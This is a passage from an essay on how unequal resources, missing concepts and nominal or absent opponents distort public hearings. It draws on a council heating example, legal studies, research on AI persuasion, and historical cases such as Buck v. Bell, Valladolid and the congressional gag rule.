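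A model may also reduce a varied group to its most typical member. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes research that compared models' answers with opinion polls. Shibani Santurkar, the first author, said that certain models often just express the dominant view within some groups and underrepresent smaller ones. If the council asks a model what critics of cages think, the model might therefore describe the animal welfare campaigner and leave out the small farmer who says cages are driving farms like his out of business. The council could ask about each kind of critic separately, but only if it knows they exist.

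## When one side has more money, skill or words

A real opponent may believe his case and still present only part of it. Suppose a town council has to decide whether landlords may let flats without heating. As in the earlier example, four considerations favour the practice and six count against it. The landlords' association finds all four of its points, but the tenants find only two of theirs, that the flats are damp and that plug-in heaters cost a lot to run.

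If the council treats the hearing as complete, it multiplies its even odds by 1.5 four times, divides them by 1.5 twice, and ends up 69 per cent confident that the practice is acceptable. All ten considerations would have left it at 31 per cent. Hearing the tenants still helps a naive council, which would have reached 84 per cent after hearing the landlords alone. But a suspicious council that heard only the landlords, and guessed that the other six points all went against them, would already have been at 31 per cent. If the tenants' appearance then convinces it that nothing is missing, it moves away from the right figure, to 69 per cent.

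Even if a council knows there are ten considerations and has heard only six, it can't tell which side the other four favour. The table assumes that each side has a fixed chance of finding each consideration that helps it, and that it presents everything it finds.

| Landlords' chance of finding each of their points | Tenants' chance of finding each of theirs | Confidence the council should have in the practice |
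|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 31% |
| 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 69% |
| 25% | 75% | 83% |
| 33% | 100% | 92% |

The council has heard the same six points in every row. Counting them works if both sides searched equally well, but can badly mislead the council if they did not. The council can't tell from the count how hard either side looked, because a side with few points may have searched poorly or had little to find. It has to ask about the search itself, for example how many tenants the speaker talked to and whether anyone asked the local hospital for its figures.

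The tenants might have missed four points because they lacked the money or time to look for them. They might also have had the evidence but presented it badly, or had no words for what was wrong. Paying for investigators would help with missing evidence, but it may do nothing for a grievance that nobody knows how to state.

### Money and experience in court

The American legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in a 1974 essay, *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, that some parties have an advantage in court before anyone presents evidence. His *Afterword* explains the essay's distinction between "one-shotters", who go to court only occasionally, and "repeat players", who have many similar cases over time.

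A tenant contesting an eviction is usually a one-shotter, and a company that lets 500 flats is a repeat player. The company can write its leases with the next dispute in mind, keep a lawyer who knows the procedure, and get to know the court's staff. Losing one case also does the company little harm, whereas the tenant may lose her home. Galanter pointed out that a repeat player can therefore settle the cases it might lose and fight the ones likely to produce a helpful ruling. A judge who later consults those rulings sees a selection shaped by repeat players, even if every ruling is accurate.

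According to *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, Galanter explained the results of trials "in essentially structural terms". If he was right, the contest would be uneven even with an impartial judge. *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* reports that in US trial courts, governments have generally won more often than businesses, and businesses more often than individuals. This fits Galanter's argument but doesn't prove it, because governments and businesses may have stronger cases. A better test would be to assign different lawyers to similar defendants.

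Philadelphia assigned lawyers to poor murder defendants almost at random. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, studied 3,157 of these defendants from 1994 to 2005. A court clerk kept a log and sent every fifth defendant to the public defenders, a nonprofit organisation with salaried staff. Judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. The two groups were broadly similar in age, criminal record and neighbourhood.

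Of the defendants who started with a private lawyer, 26.2 per cent received a life sentence, compared with 19.5 per cent of those who started with a public defender. This gap of 6.7 points understates the difference between the lawyers, because many defendants changed lawyers. By the formal arraignment, public defenders represented 59.2 per cent of the defendants they had started with and 15.5 per cent of the others, a difference of about 44 points. Anderson and Heaton therefore divided 6.7 by 0.44 to get about 15 points. After adjusting for each defendant's age, record and charges, they estimated that a public defender lowered the chance of a life sentence by 16 points, or 62 per cent, and expected time in prison by 2.6 years, or 24 per cent.

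The estimate for murder convictions is less secure. The reported reduction is 11 percentage points from 56.5 per cent, but it is only 5 points without the adjustments, and the larger figure would not stay statistically significant after correcting for testing several outcomes. The type of lawyer made no clear difference to the chance of being convicted on at least one charge. Public defenders' clients pleaded guilty much more often, probably to lesser charges that spared them a life sentence.

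Public defenders worked in pairs, with investigators and their own budget for expert witnesses, while appointed lawyers had to ask a judge for money to hire an expert. The county paid appointed lawyers a flat $1,333 for preparing a case that ended before trial and $2,000 for one that went to trial. In one group of federal murder cases, the median preparation time was 436 hours. A Philadelphia lawyer who matched that for $2,000 would have earned less than $5 an hour. After interviewing 20 judges and lawyers, Anderson and Heaton concluded that appointed lawyers got worse results because they prepared less.

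Anderson worked for the public defenders' organisation until 2004, which is a bigger concern for the interviews than for the court records. The study also can't separate the effect of money from that of skill, because the public defenders were both better funded and experienced specialists. A shorter sentence isn't always the right one, either. But the clerk's log had nothing to do with what the defendants had done, so some sentences evidently depended on the lawyer as well as the facts. There is no obvious reason why preparation would matter less at a council hearing, where nobody has to provide the tenants with a lawyer.

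### Grievances that have no name yet

Someone may know all the facts and still be unable to say what is wrong. In *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2016) calls one form of this *hermeneutical injustice*. It happens when a person cannot make sense of an important experience, or cannot explain it to someone who needs to understand it, because people like her have had too little say in shaping the concepts everyone shares.

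Fricker's main example is Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University, where a professor repeatedly made unwanted sexual advances to her. Fricker dates the events to the late 1960s, though other accounts put them in the 1970s. Wood found his behaviour upsetting and demeaning, but sensed that these words did not capture it. She left her job and could not make an official understand why. She and other women then compared their experiences, settled on the name "sexual harassment" and pressed for everyone to use it.

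If Wood had faced the professor at a hearing before the term "sexual harassment" existed, with equal time and equally good lawyers, she could have described a touch, a remark and an unwanted kiss. The professor's lawyer could have called each one a clumsy compliment or a misunderstanding, and the judge might have treated them as separate, trivial incidents. The concept would have let the judge see them as parts of a single wrong, in which a man uses his position to force sexual attention on a woman who needs her job. A hired investigator might only have found more incidents that seemed trivial without that concept.

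Fricker argues that powerful groups are likely to be "over-contributors" to the shared stock of concepts. She connects this with *testimonial injustice*, in which prejudice makes a listener give a speaker less credibility. If listeners keep dismissing what a group says, the group's ideas are less likely to enter the common vocabulary, and its members have more trouble explaining themselves the next time.

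The people affected often have a concept that the judge lacks. Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, discusses critics who accuse Fricker of overlooking marginalised groups that have their own concepts. Fricker replies that her account always allowed for such groups. One of her original examples was an educated man in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love* who knows exactly what is happening when a religious fanatic stalks him, but finds that the police form has no box for it. He needs a listener who will learn an unfamiliar idea, whereas Wood first needed time with people who had been through the same thing.

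A new name doesn't prove that a complaint is right. Advocates also invent names to win arguments. The landlords, for example, might call a heating requirement a "warmth tax". The judge has to understand Wood's claim before she can assess it, but she doesn't have to accept it on trust. She can ask which acts a name covers and why they belong together, and then decide whether those acts are wrong.

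### Why the people harmed often argue less well

A harmful practice can weaken the people who would argue against it. A tenant made ill by the cold has less energy to collect evidence, while the landlords can pay for their case with rent from the disputed flats. Each landlord also has a lot of money at stake, whereas a tenant who campaigns carries most of the burden herself and shares the benefit with every other tenant. She may also worry that her landlord won't renew her lease. The slave trade was a far more extreme case, in which the merchants had a spokesman before the Privy Council while the captives were chained on ships.

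Mill observed that people with unpopular opinions also have to speak more moderately than their opponents. He thought abuse did the most harm when used against the "comparatively defenceless", and that its worst form was to call opponents bad and immoral. Those who hold an unpopular opinion are usually few and uninfluential, so hardly anyone else cares whether they get justice. They cannot reply in kind, because abuse would only damage their own cause. Mill added that abuse from the stronger side deters people from expressing unpopular opinions and from listening to anyone who does.

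The weaker side needs more self-control as well as more money. A tenant who tells the council that her cold flat put her baby in hospital has to speak calmly, or the council may dismiss her as hysterical. If she is too calm, it may conclude that the flat was not so cold. Mill wanted every side of a question to be "so advocated as to be listened to", and a turn to speak is not enough to ensure that.

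Suppose the town already requires heating, and the landlords ask the council to drop the rule. The tenants who campaigned for it have moved away or stopped meeting, since they had won. Each side gets ten minutes. The council hears four points for unheated flats and two against, and repeals a rule that the full evidence supported. This is moral regress, because the town has replaced a better practice with a worse one, even though the hearing treated both sides identically. If the council refuses, the landlords can apply again. If each application has an independent one-in-five chance of success, five applications would give them about a two-in-three chance of winning at least once.

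An unequal hearing favours the better-equipped side, and that side is sometimes right. A wealthy charity might easily out-argue a few careless landlords. Reformers can also win from a weak position if they keep collecting evidence for long enough, as the abolitionists did. If the council held no hearing, the landlords would keep their influence, because they could talk to councillors in private.

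### AI on one side, on both or on neither

AI models could change which side has the better advocate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on a UK policy, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved these ratings on a 100-point scale, compared with people who chatted to an AI about something non-political.

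| Persuader | Movement towards the persuader's position |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. Before coaching, they shifted listeners' views nearly twice as much as ordinary people did, so skill made a large difference even without AI.

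The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were hardly more likely to think a persuader had lied when more of the claims were inaccurate.

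An advocate can make more claims without finding anything new. If the landlords' AI presents each of their four points in three versions, and the tenants present each of their six once, a council that counts every version as a separate claim will end up 92 per cent confident in the landlords' case, which is much too high, even though it has heard every point from both sides.

Each conversation in these experiments had only one persuader, so they didn't test what happens when two oppose each other. The following rough estimates assume that opposing effects simply subtract. If neither side uses AI, elite debaters hired by the landlords would beat an ordinary tenant by 3.6 points. If only the landlords use it, their lead over that tenant would grow to about 8 points. If only the tenants use it, they would beat the landlords' debaters by about 4.6 points. If both sides use the same model equally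 well, neither would lead.

The poorer side could therefore gain a great deal from cheap AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that it might help small charities and grassroots activists. They also warn that the most capable systems may go to organisations that are already powerful. Even if both sides had equal access, the companies that build the models could influence the outcome by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

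Equally persuasive advocates may still have unequal evidence. The landlords can give their AI years of heating bills and complaints, while the tenants' AI can use only what someone has published or told it. If each model makes 37 claims, the council has 74 to check in an evening. The effects of persuasion fade over time, but that helps little if the council votes the same night. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

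### What the remedies leave uncorrected

Paying for the tenants' advocate is the obvious remedy, but the terms of payment clearly matter, since the county paid for both kinds of lawyer compared in the Philadelphia study. A tenants' lawyer on a flat fee has little financial reason to keep investigating. The Philadelphia judges who appointed lawyers also had to pay them from the court's own budget, which gave the judges a reason to prefer cheap ones. A council that pays the tenants' lawyer directly would have a similar conflict of interest. An independent, salaried team would avoid both problems, though Anderson and Heaton lacked the data to calculate the public defenders' cost per case.

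Tenants can also organise. Advicenow's *Why the "haves" come out ahead*, a summary on a British legal information site, notes that Galanter asks whether "have-nots" could achieve reform by acting together. A tenants' union can keep records and remember what the landlords argued last time, so it turns many one-shotters into something like a repeat player. It may still overlook members whose problems are unusual.

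Equal budgets are less fair when one side's evidence costs more to find. The landlords' evidence may be in a filing cabinet, while the tenants' is scattered across hundreds of flats. If each point costs the landlords £100 to find and the tenants £300, a budget of £600 each lets the landlords find all four of their points and the tenants only two of their six. That puts the council back at 69 per cent. The tenants would need £1,800 to find all six.

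The experiment with the restricted AI suggests that equal word limits can stop one side from gaining an advantage by saying more. But the restriction also took about 12 points out of 100 off people's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned. A limit can also hurt the side with more to say. If each side has room for only four points, the council hears four from each and settles at 50 per cent.

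A judge can ask questions that help a nervous tenant present evidence the tenant already has, and can ask the landlords for their repair records. But the judge will mostly ask about what she already thinks is relevant. Someone presumably asked Carmita Wood why she had left her job, but being asked did not give her the concept she needed to answer.

The council could instead put the burden of proof on the landlords and allow unheated flats only if it is at least 75 per cent confident that they are acceptable. At 69 per cent it would refuse, which is the right decision on the full evidence. But if the tenants had found only one point, the council would be 77 per cent confident and the landlords would win. The burden would also block a practice that deserved 70 per cent confidence after a full and fair hearing.

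Someone also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. Placing it on whoever wants change makes an existing heating rule harder to remove, but it also makes it harder to introduce one where flats are unheated. It might be better to place the burden on anyone whose practice could seriously hurt others, but the council may not notice the danger if the people at risk can't explain it.

Having the same AI model argue both sides removes the gap between a fluent speaker and a halting one, though the model may still argue better for the answer it usually gives. The model also learned from published writers, many of whom probably belong to the groups that Fricker calls over-contributors. A model trained only on text from before anyone spoke of sexual harassment could have written Wood an eloquent statement about her personal reasons for leaving, but it would not have learned the term for what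 happened to her.

An editor, or an AI, could rewrite both cases in one plain style, so that the council cannot reward the smoother speaker or punish the angrier one. This answers much of Mill's complaint about tone, but one side would still have four points and the other two. It also may not reduce an AI's advantage much. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the advantage did not shrink when they adjusted for how often persuaders hedged or used emphatic words, so merging repeated claims might help more than changing the tone. Rewriting can also remove a consideration. For example, an editor in Wood's day might have changed the unfamiliar phrase "sexual harassment" to "unwelcome flirting". The tenants should therefore be able to reject a version that loses their meaning.

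Wood found her concept by talking with other women outside any hearing. A council could pay for a room and childcare so that tenants can meet without landlords or officials several weeks before a hearing. They might discover that the mould, the children's coughs and the ignored repair requests are parts of one problem. This could take longer than the council can wait, so the council could also agree to reopen the question whenever the tenants can state something it has not heard. Landlords could use the same right to keep reopening the question, so the council would have to require something new from them too.

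## When the opponent is absent or only nominal

The tenants in the heating example found only two of their six points, but they spoke for themselves and wanted to win. In some disputes, the people with most at stake are absent, or their representative does not want them to win. Having such a representative can be worse than an openly one-sided hearing. A suspicious council that heard only the landlords would have allowed for what they left out. If a tenants' representative had attended and raised no objection, the council might have concluded there was nothing to object to, and its confidence in unheated flats would have risen from 31 to 84 per cent.

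### Valladolid, 1550–51

In April 1550 Charles V, the Holy Roman Emperor and king of Spain, halted the conquest of the Americas because he had moral doubts about it. According to History Today's *The Valladolid Debate on the Rights of Indigenous People*, more than a dozen theologians, officials and administrators then met in Valladolid to hear arguments from Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a humanist scholar, and Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar who had lived in the Americas and held the office of Protector of the Indians.

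According to Lehigh University's *New Spain*, Sepúlveda cited Aristotle, St Augustine and others to argue for war on Indigenous people, to subjugate and convert them and to punish their crimes against natural law. He argued that such a war would save people from human sacrifice, cannibalism and idolatry. Las Casas denied that Indigenous people were barbarous, opposed converting them by force, and attacked the authority of Sepúlveda's sources.

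Las Casas opposed Sepúlveda sincerely and knew the colonies first-hand, an advantage most disputes lack. But no Indigenous person argued before the panel, and the two men agreed on much that an Indigenous speaker might have disputed.

Las Casas and Sepúlveda both thought that Indigenous people should become Christians, and neither argued that they might do better to keep their own religions permanently. Shilliam explains in *The Valladolid Debate* that Las Casas rejected the common belief that climate made some peoples inferior to others. He cared about whether Indigenous people were disposed to convert peacefully, and he thought they were very much so. He was therefore defending them partly on the ground that they would make good Christians. Pope Paul III had made a similar argument in 1537, when he declared that they could understand the Catholic faith and that, according to his information,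 they very much wanted it.

Both men also took some form of Spanish authority for granted. Catherine Addington writes in Mere Orthodoxy that Spain was not seriously considering withdrawal by 1550, and that the debate was about how to treat Indigenous people rather than whether to conquer them. This may go a little too far, since Charles had halted new conquests and Sepúlveda was defending war, but it fits the way Las Casas's side argued. According to Macmillan's textbook section *European Debates About Indigenous Peoples*, that side portrayed Indigenous people as rational, innocent children who deserved protection and tutelage from more advanced civilisations. Anyone who accepted this defence therefore also accepted that somebody else should be in charge of them.

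Las Casas and Sepúlveda did not raise these questions because neither of them doubted the answers. They were probably not hiding anything, unlike the rival egg farmers who both kept quiet about the male chicks. A listener who looks only for hidden interests will miss omissions that come from shared assumptions.

An Indigenous speaker could have asked what right the king of Spain had to settle the matter. He could have described his people's laws and courts, and said whether they wanted missionaries or preferred the Spanish to give back the land and leave. When Sepúlveda brought up human sacrifice, he could have asked about the burning of heretics in Spain. One speaker would not have been enough, because Indigenous people did not all want the same things. The Tlaxcalans, who had fought beside the Spanish against the Aztecs, might have asked for privileges that their neighbours would have resented.

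The panel might well have dismissed such a speaker out of prejudice and listened to a friar who said much less. That is a reason to have Las Casas speak too, but not to have him replace that speaker.

Both men later claimed that the panel had ruled in their favour, but no surviving record confirms either claim. Later critics therefore had no reasoned decision to attack.

### Buck v. Bell, 1927

In 1924 Virginia passed a law allowing state institutions to sterilise inmates whom they judged to be "feebleminded", insane or epileptic and likely to have children with the same condition. Its supporters called it applied science and said it would benefit the patients, who could then leave the institutions and earn a living. Albert Priddy ran the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded and had been sterilising women there for years. One of them had sued him and lost, but he still wanted the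 courts to approve the new law before he relied on it. For the test case, he and the Colony's board chose Carrie Buck, an 18-year-old who had recently had a baby outside marriage. Priddy died before the trial court ruled, so the case, Buck v. Bell, bears the name of his successor.

On paper, the law gave patients a fair procedure, with notice, a guardian, a hearing and a right of appeal. Buck had a lawyer all the way to the US Supreme Court, which upheld the law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote of Buck, her mother and her daughter that "three generations of imbeciles are enough," and he praised the law's "very careful provisions" for protecting patients from abuse.

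Lombardo (1985), in *Three Generations, No Imbeciles*, used private letters and hospital board minutes to investigate Buck's lawyer, Irving Whitehead. Whitehead had grown up on the farm next to Aubrey Strode's. Strode wrote the sterilisation law and represented the Colony in court. As one of the Colony's first directors, Whitehead had approved Priddy's requests to sterilise more than two dozen women. The Colony opened a building named partly after him two months before Buck arrived. Six days before the trial, Strode recommended Whitehead for a government job.

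At the trial, Strode presented eleven witnesses and a written deposition from Harry Laughlin, a well-known eugenicist. Seven of the eleven had never met Buck or would not give an opinion on her mental condition. Whitehead called no witnesses, though Lombardo lists a good deal of evidence he could have used.

| What the state's side claimed | What Whitehead left unsaid |
|---|---|
| Buck was feebleminded | She had reached the sixth grade in five years, and a teacher had rated her behaviour and lessons "very good" |
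| She was illegitimate | Her parents married in 1896, and local records show no divorce before her birth |
| She was immoral | She went to church and sang in choirs, and she later said that her foster mother's nephew had raped her |
| Her daughter was also defective | The witness had said only that the baby was "not quite normal", at seven months old |
| Laughlin had confirmed the diagnosis | Laughlin had never examined her and relied on what Priddy told him |

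The rape would also have explained why her foster parents were so keen for the Colony to take her. They told Priddy they would gladly have her back once he had sterilised her.

Lack of money and laziness are unlikely explanations for Whitehead's poor work. The Colony's records show that he collected more than $1,000 in fees. The board's minutes show that he and Strode appeared before it together in December 1925, after Virginia's highest court had ruled against Buck. They advised the board to take the case to the US Supreme Court, because "we could not hope to have a more favorable situation than this one".

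After the Supreme Court's decision caused a public outcry, Whitehead asked for a rehearing. He argued for the first time that competent medical and sociological authorities all over the country denied the benefits of sterilisation. Lombardo takes this as a sign that Whitehead had known the best arguments all along. The Court refused to rehear the case, and Bell sterilised Buck in October 1927.

Whitehead seems to have wanted his own client to lose. The minutes that Lombardo quotes do not record an agreement to lose, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a lawyer to tell his client's opponents that their position could hardly be better. Friendship between opposing lawyers proves little, especially in a small county, and Lombardo doesn't rest his case on it. Whitehead's private opinion of eugenics would not have mattered if he had still defended his client, as barristers often defend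 people they don't believe.

A real opponent could have challenged both the facts of Buck's case and the law itself. The school register and the marriage record might have saved Buck, but only by showing that she did not fit the law's description. Lombardo says this would not justify operating on people who did fit it. To protect them, the opponent would have had to attack the theory that feeblemindedness, crime and poverty run in families, and then argue that even if it were true, the state may not operate on people against their will.

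Lombardo thinks a proper defence might have overturned the law. State courts had already struck down several similar laws, which supports his view, but eight of the nine justices voted to uphold this one, and that is a large majority to shift. After the Court upheld the law without hearing such a defence, other states copied it, and Virginia had sterilised more than 8,300 inmates under it by 1972.

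### The gag rule, 1836–44

In the mid-1830s the American Anti-Slavery Society organised petitions asking Congress to abolish slavery in Washington, DC. It chose the capital because the Constitution clearly gave Congress power over it, so members could not say the question was outside their control. The House of Representatives responded by resolving to lay every petition about slavery on the table, without printing it, sending it to a committee or taking any further action (Jenkins and Stewart, 2003, *The Gag Rule, Congressional Politics, and the Growth of Anti-Slavery Popular Politics*).

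The House passed the first gag rule against antislavery petitions in 1836. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, the House renewed the rule each session until 1840, when it adopted a standing rule that lasted until 1844. The 1840 version was harsher because the House would no longer receive the petitions at all.

The record of those years shows a long and bitter argument between two determined sides, but mostly about petitions. John Quincy Adams, a former president then in the House, led the opposition and tried one parliamentary trick after another. According to the National Archives' *Struggles over Slavery*, Adams held that it was wrong to stifle the right to petition, whatever one thought of slavery. A member could therefore agree with him completely on this and still think slavery was acceptable.

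Enslaved people had even less of a hearing. In February 1837 Adams tried to present a petition that appeared to come from slaves. Some members tried to censure him, and the House then voted that slaves had no right to petition it. The House could have tested the moral claim by asking people in the city what it was like to be owned, or to see a trader take away a child, and by making the defenders of slavery answer them.

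The suppression became evidence because everyone could see it. Jenkins and Stewart say that most white northerners had little sympathy for enslaved people in the South. But even northerners who had not read a single petition could see from the gag rule that the defence of slavery now depended on limiting their own rights, which gave them a different reason to care.

It was much weaker evidence that slavery's defenders had no answer. Suppose a voter thinks that politicians who cannot answer an argument will block it 60 per cent of the time, and that politicians who can answer it will still block it 30 per cent of the time to keep the peace. If she starts with even odds that they have no answer, learning that they blocked it raises those odds to 2 to 1. But the wish to keep the peace was strong in this case. Democratic leaders wanted to hold the northern and southern wings of their party together,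 and the committee that proposed the rule said it hoped to restore "tranquility to the public mind". If politicians who had an answer would have blocked the petitions anyway, the voter should hardly change her odds.

The rule did not silence the petitioners. The Harvard Gazette (2015) reports that women's groups in Massachusetts sent Congress 3,100 antislavery petitions in one campaign in 1836, twice as many as men sent, and that the rule partly inspired them. Carpenter and Moore (2014), in *When Canvassers Became Activists*, studied more than 8,500 petitions from 1833 to 1845. They found that women collected at least 50 per cent more signatures than men who circulated the same requests in the same places, and they argue that the work gave women skills and contacts for later campaigns. The National Archives gives a far higher total, more than 130,000 petitions in 1837–38 alone. The counts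 are therefore uncertain, but nobody seems to think the numbers fell.

*Causal inference and American political development* (2020) concludes that the rule backfired, and that many northern Democrats dropped their support for it because they feared losing their seats. The House repealed it in December 1844 by 108 votes to 80.

It is hard to tell how much the suppression helped the Society, which had other advantages. In 1835, before the first gag, it already had more than 400 chapters, along with rich backers and a religious revival to draw on. By 1840 it had more than 2,000 chapters. Jenkins and Stewart also show that the harsher rule of 1840 lost the support of about 20 members and passed by only 114 votes to 108, so a small change of opinion was enough to end it. Supporters of the gag might have kept the milder version for longer.

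The Senate handled the same petitions more cleverly, by receiving them and immediately rejecting their requests. *Meaning of the right of petition*, a dissertation on northern opinion, calls this rule successful. The House spent nine years fighting over its own rule. The Senate considered the case against slavery no more seriously than the House did, but a petitioner it had politely turned down could not easily tell her neighbours that Congress had silenced her. So an institution that wants to avoid an argument may do better to hear it and ignore it than to ban it.

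The petitioners did not get a real answer after the repeal either. According to Revolutionary Spaces, a history organisation in Boston, the old idea that government must respond to petitions had by then faded from neglect. Congress did not abolish slavery in the capital until 1862.

### Speaking for those who cannot

Carrie Buck and the enslaved petitioners could speak, and so could Indigenous Americans with an interpreter. Hens, babies and people not yet born cannot argue their own case, so they need a *proxy*, an advocate who argues it for them.

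How much a proxy can learn depends on whom he speaks for. Someone speaking for hens can offer them two kinds of floor and see which they choose, or measure how hard they will push a door to reach a nest. These tests show what the hens want at that moment, but not whether the choice is good for them in the long run or how much their wishes should count against cheaper eggs. A proxy for a young child can see pain and fear, and can talk to people who were once in the same position. A proxy for people in the year 2200 has nobody to observe. He can safely say they will need food and clean water, but can only guess what they will value.

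A proxy who does not know what the people he speaks for want will be tempted to substitute his own ideals. Las Casas knew a great deal about how the Spanish treated Indigenous people, but he wanted for them what a Dominican friar would want. Someone who speaks for future generations may likewise assume that they would all share his politics.

A proxy can still be useful by pointing out what nobody knows. Buck's daughter Vivian was part of the case against her mother, and no one spoke for Vivian. She later did well at school and once made the honour roll, before dying of an infection at eight. A proxy in 1924 could not have known how she would do at school, but he could have said that nobody can tell from a remark about a seven-month-old baby whether she has a hereditary mental defect.

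The choice of proxy matters as much as his knowledge. Virginia's law gave every patient facing sterilisation a paid guardian. Lombardo found that Robert Shelton was the only guardian for the Colony's inmates for at least ten years, and that he often appeared for as many as 25 of them at once. The job took so little work that he agreed to accept less than the legal fee. Shelton hired Whitehead. When Strode asked Buck at her hearing whether she had anything to say, she replied, "No sir, I have not, it is up to my people." Strode later became a judge, and sometimes approved the appointment of guardians for sterilisation hearings.

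The party that would gain from a weak proxy should not choose him, so egg producers should not pick the hens' advocate. But animal welfare campaigners have interests too. A charity that raises money by opposing all egg farming might choose someone who rejects larger cages because he wants no cages at all, and the hens would stay in the small ones. Two bodies with different interests, such as a veterinary association and a campaign group, could each appoint a proxy. This costs more, and the two proxies may contradict each other in public. I think the contradictions are mostly an advantage, because they show the judge which claims about hens are uncertain.

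The hardest problem is noticing when a proxy fails. Somebody other than the represented party has to check, because a hen can't complain or find another lawyer as an ordinary client can, and the people of 2200 will discover the failure long after anyone can correct it.

A simple check is to count how often the proxy objects. Suppose one in five operations an institution proposes is wrong even by its own rules. The chance that a batch of 25 contains no wrong ones is then about 0.4 per cent, so a guardian who lets all 25 through has almost certainly missed something. The count won't catch a proxy who objects now and then for show. To catch one, the institution could give a few of the same cases to a second advocate, without telling the first, and compare their findings. Children can eventually judge their proxies for themselves, and somebody should ask them. For future people, the best check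 may be how much of what the proxy predicted ten years ago came true.

Even a good proxy can make decision-makers too confident that the absent party has been protected. Holmes was reassured by the law's safeguards, which included the guardian. Members of a council with a seat for "future generations" may believe they have considered those generations' interests, regardless of who holds the seat. And since hens cannot contradict a person who claims to speak for them, the judge should give weight to the evidence that person brings and very little to his title as their representative.

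### Signs of a nominal opponent

Lombardo read the minutes of private meetings sixty years later. A listener usually can't, but these cases suggest some things she can look for at the time.

She can ask who chose the opponent and what he stands to lose if he is defeated. Buck's lawyer was a former director of the institution he was supposed to be fighting, and a few questions about his career would have revealed that. Payment by the other side is weak evidence that the opposition is nominal, because the state also pays public defenders, some of whom are very good. It matters more whether the other side can reward him for losing.

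She can also check one of the first side's claims herself. In Buck's case, this would have taken an afternoon with the Charlottesville school registers. Every advocate overlooks something, and some hold points back for tactical reasons. But when an opponent misses one easy reply after another, and every miss helps the other side, she should stop treating his silence as a sign that there was nothing to say.

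The Valladolid debate would have passed both tests, because Las Casas was independent and attacked Sepúlveda's claims energetically. There she would have had to write down what the absent people would most likely ask for, then check whether either speaker had mentioned it. If an obvious request such as "leave" never comes up, even to be rejected, the debate probably covers only options that suit the participants. She may guess wrongly what the absent people want, so it is better to ask them if she can.

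The gag rule is a reason to watch for debates that shift from a claim to who may speak, when and in what form. Such arguments are sometimes necessary, and Adams was right to make his. But if a debate has gone on for years and a listener still can't say how one side answers the other's main point, the two sides have not debated the claim itself. The Senate's method is harder to spot because the petitions arrived and senators voted on them. She would have to check whether any senator had replied to what the petitions said.
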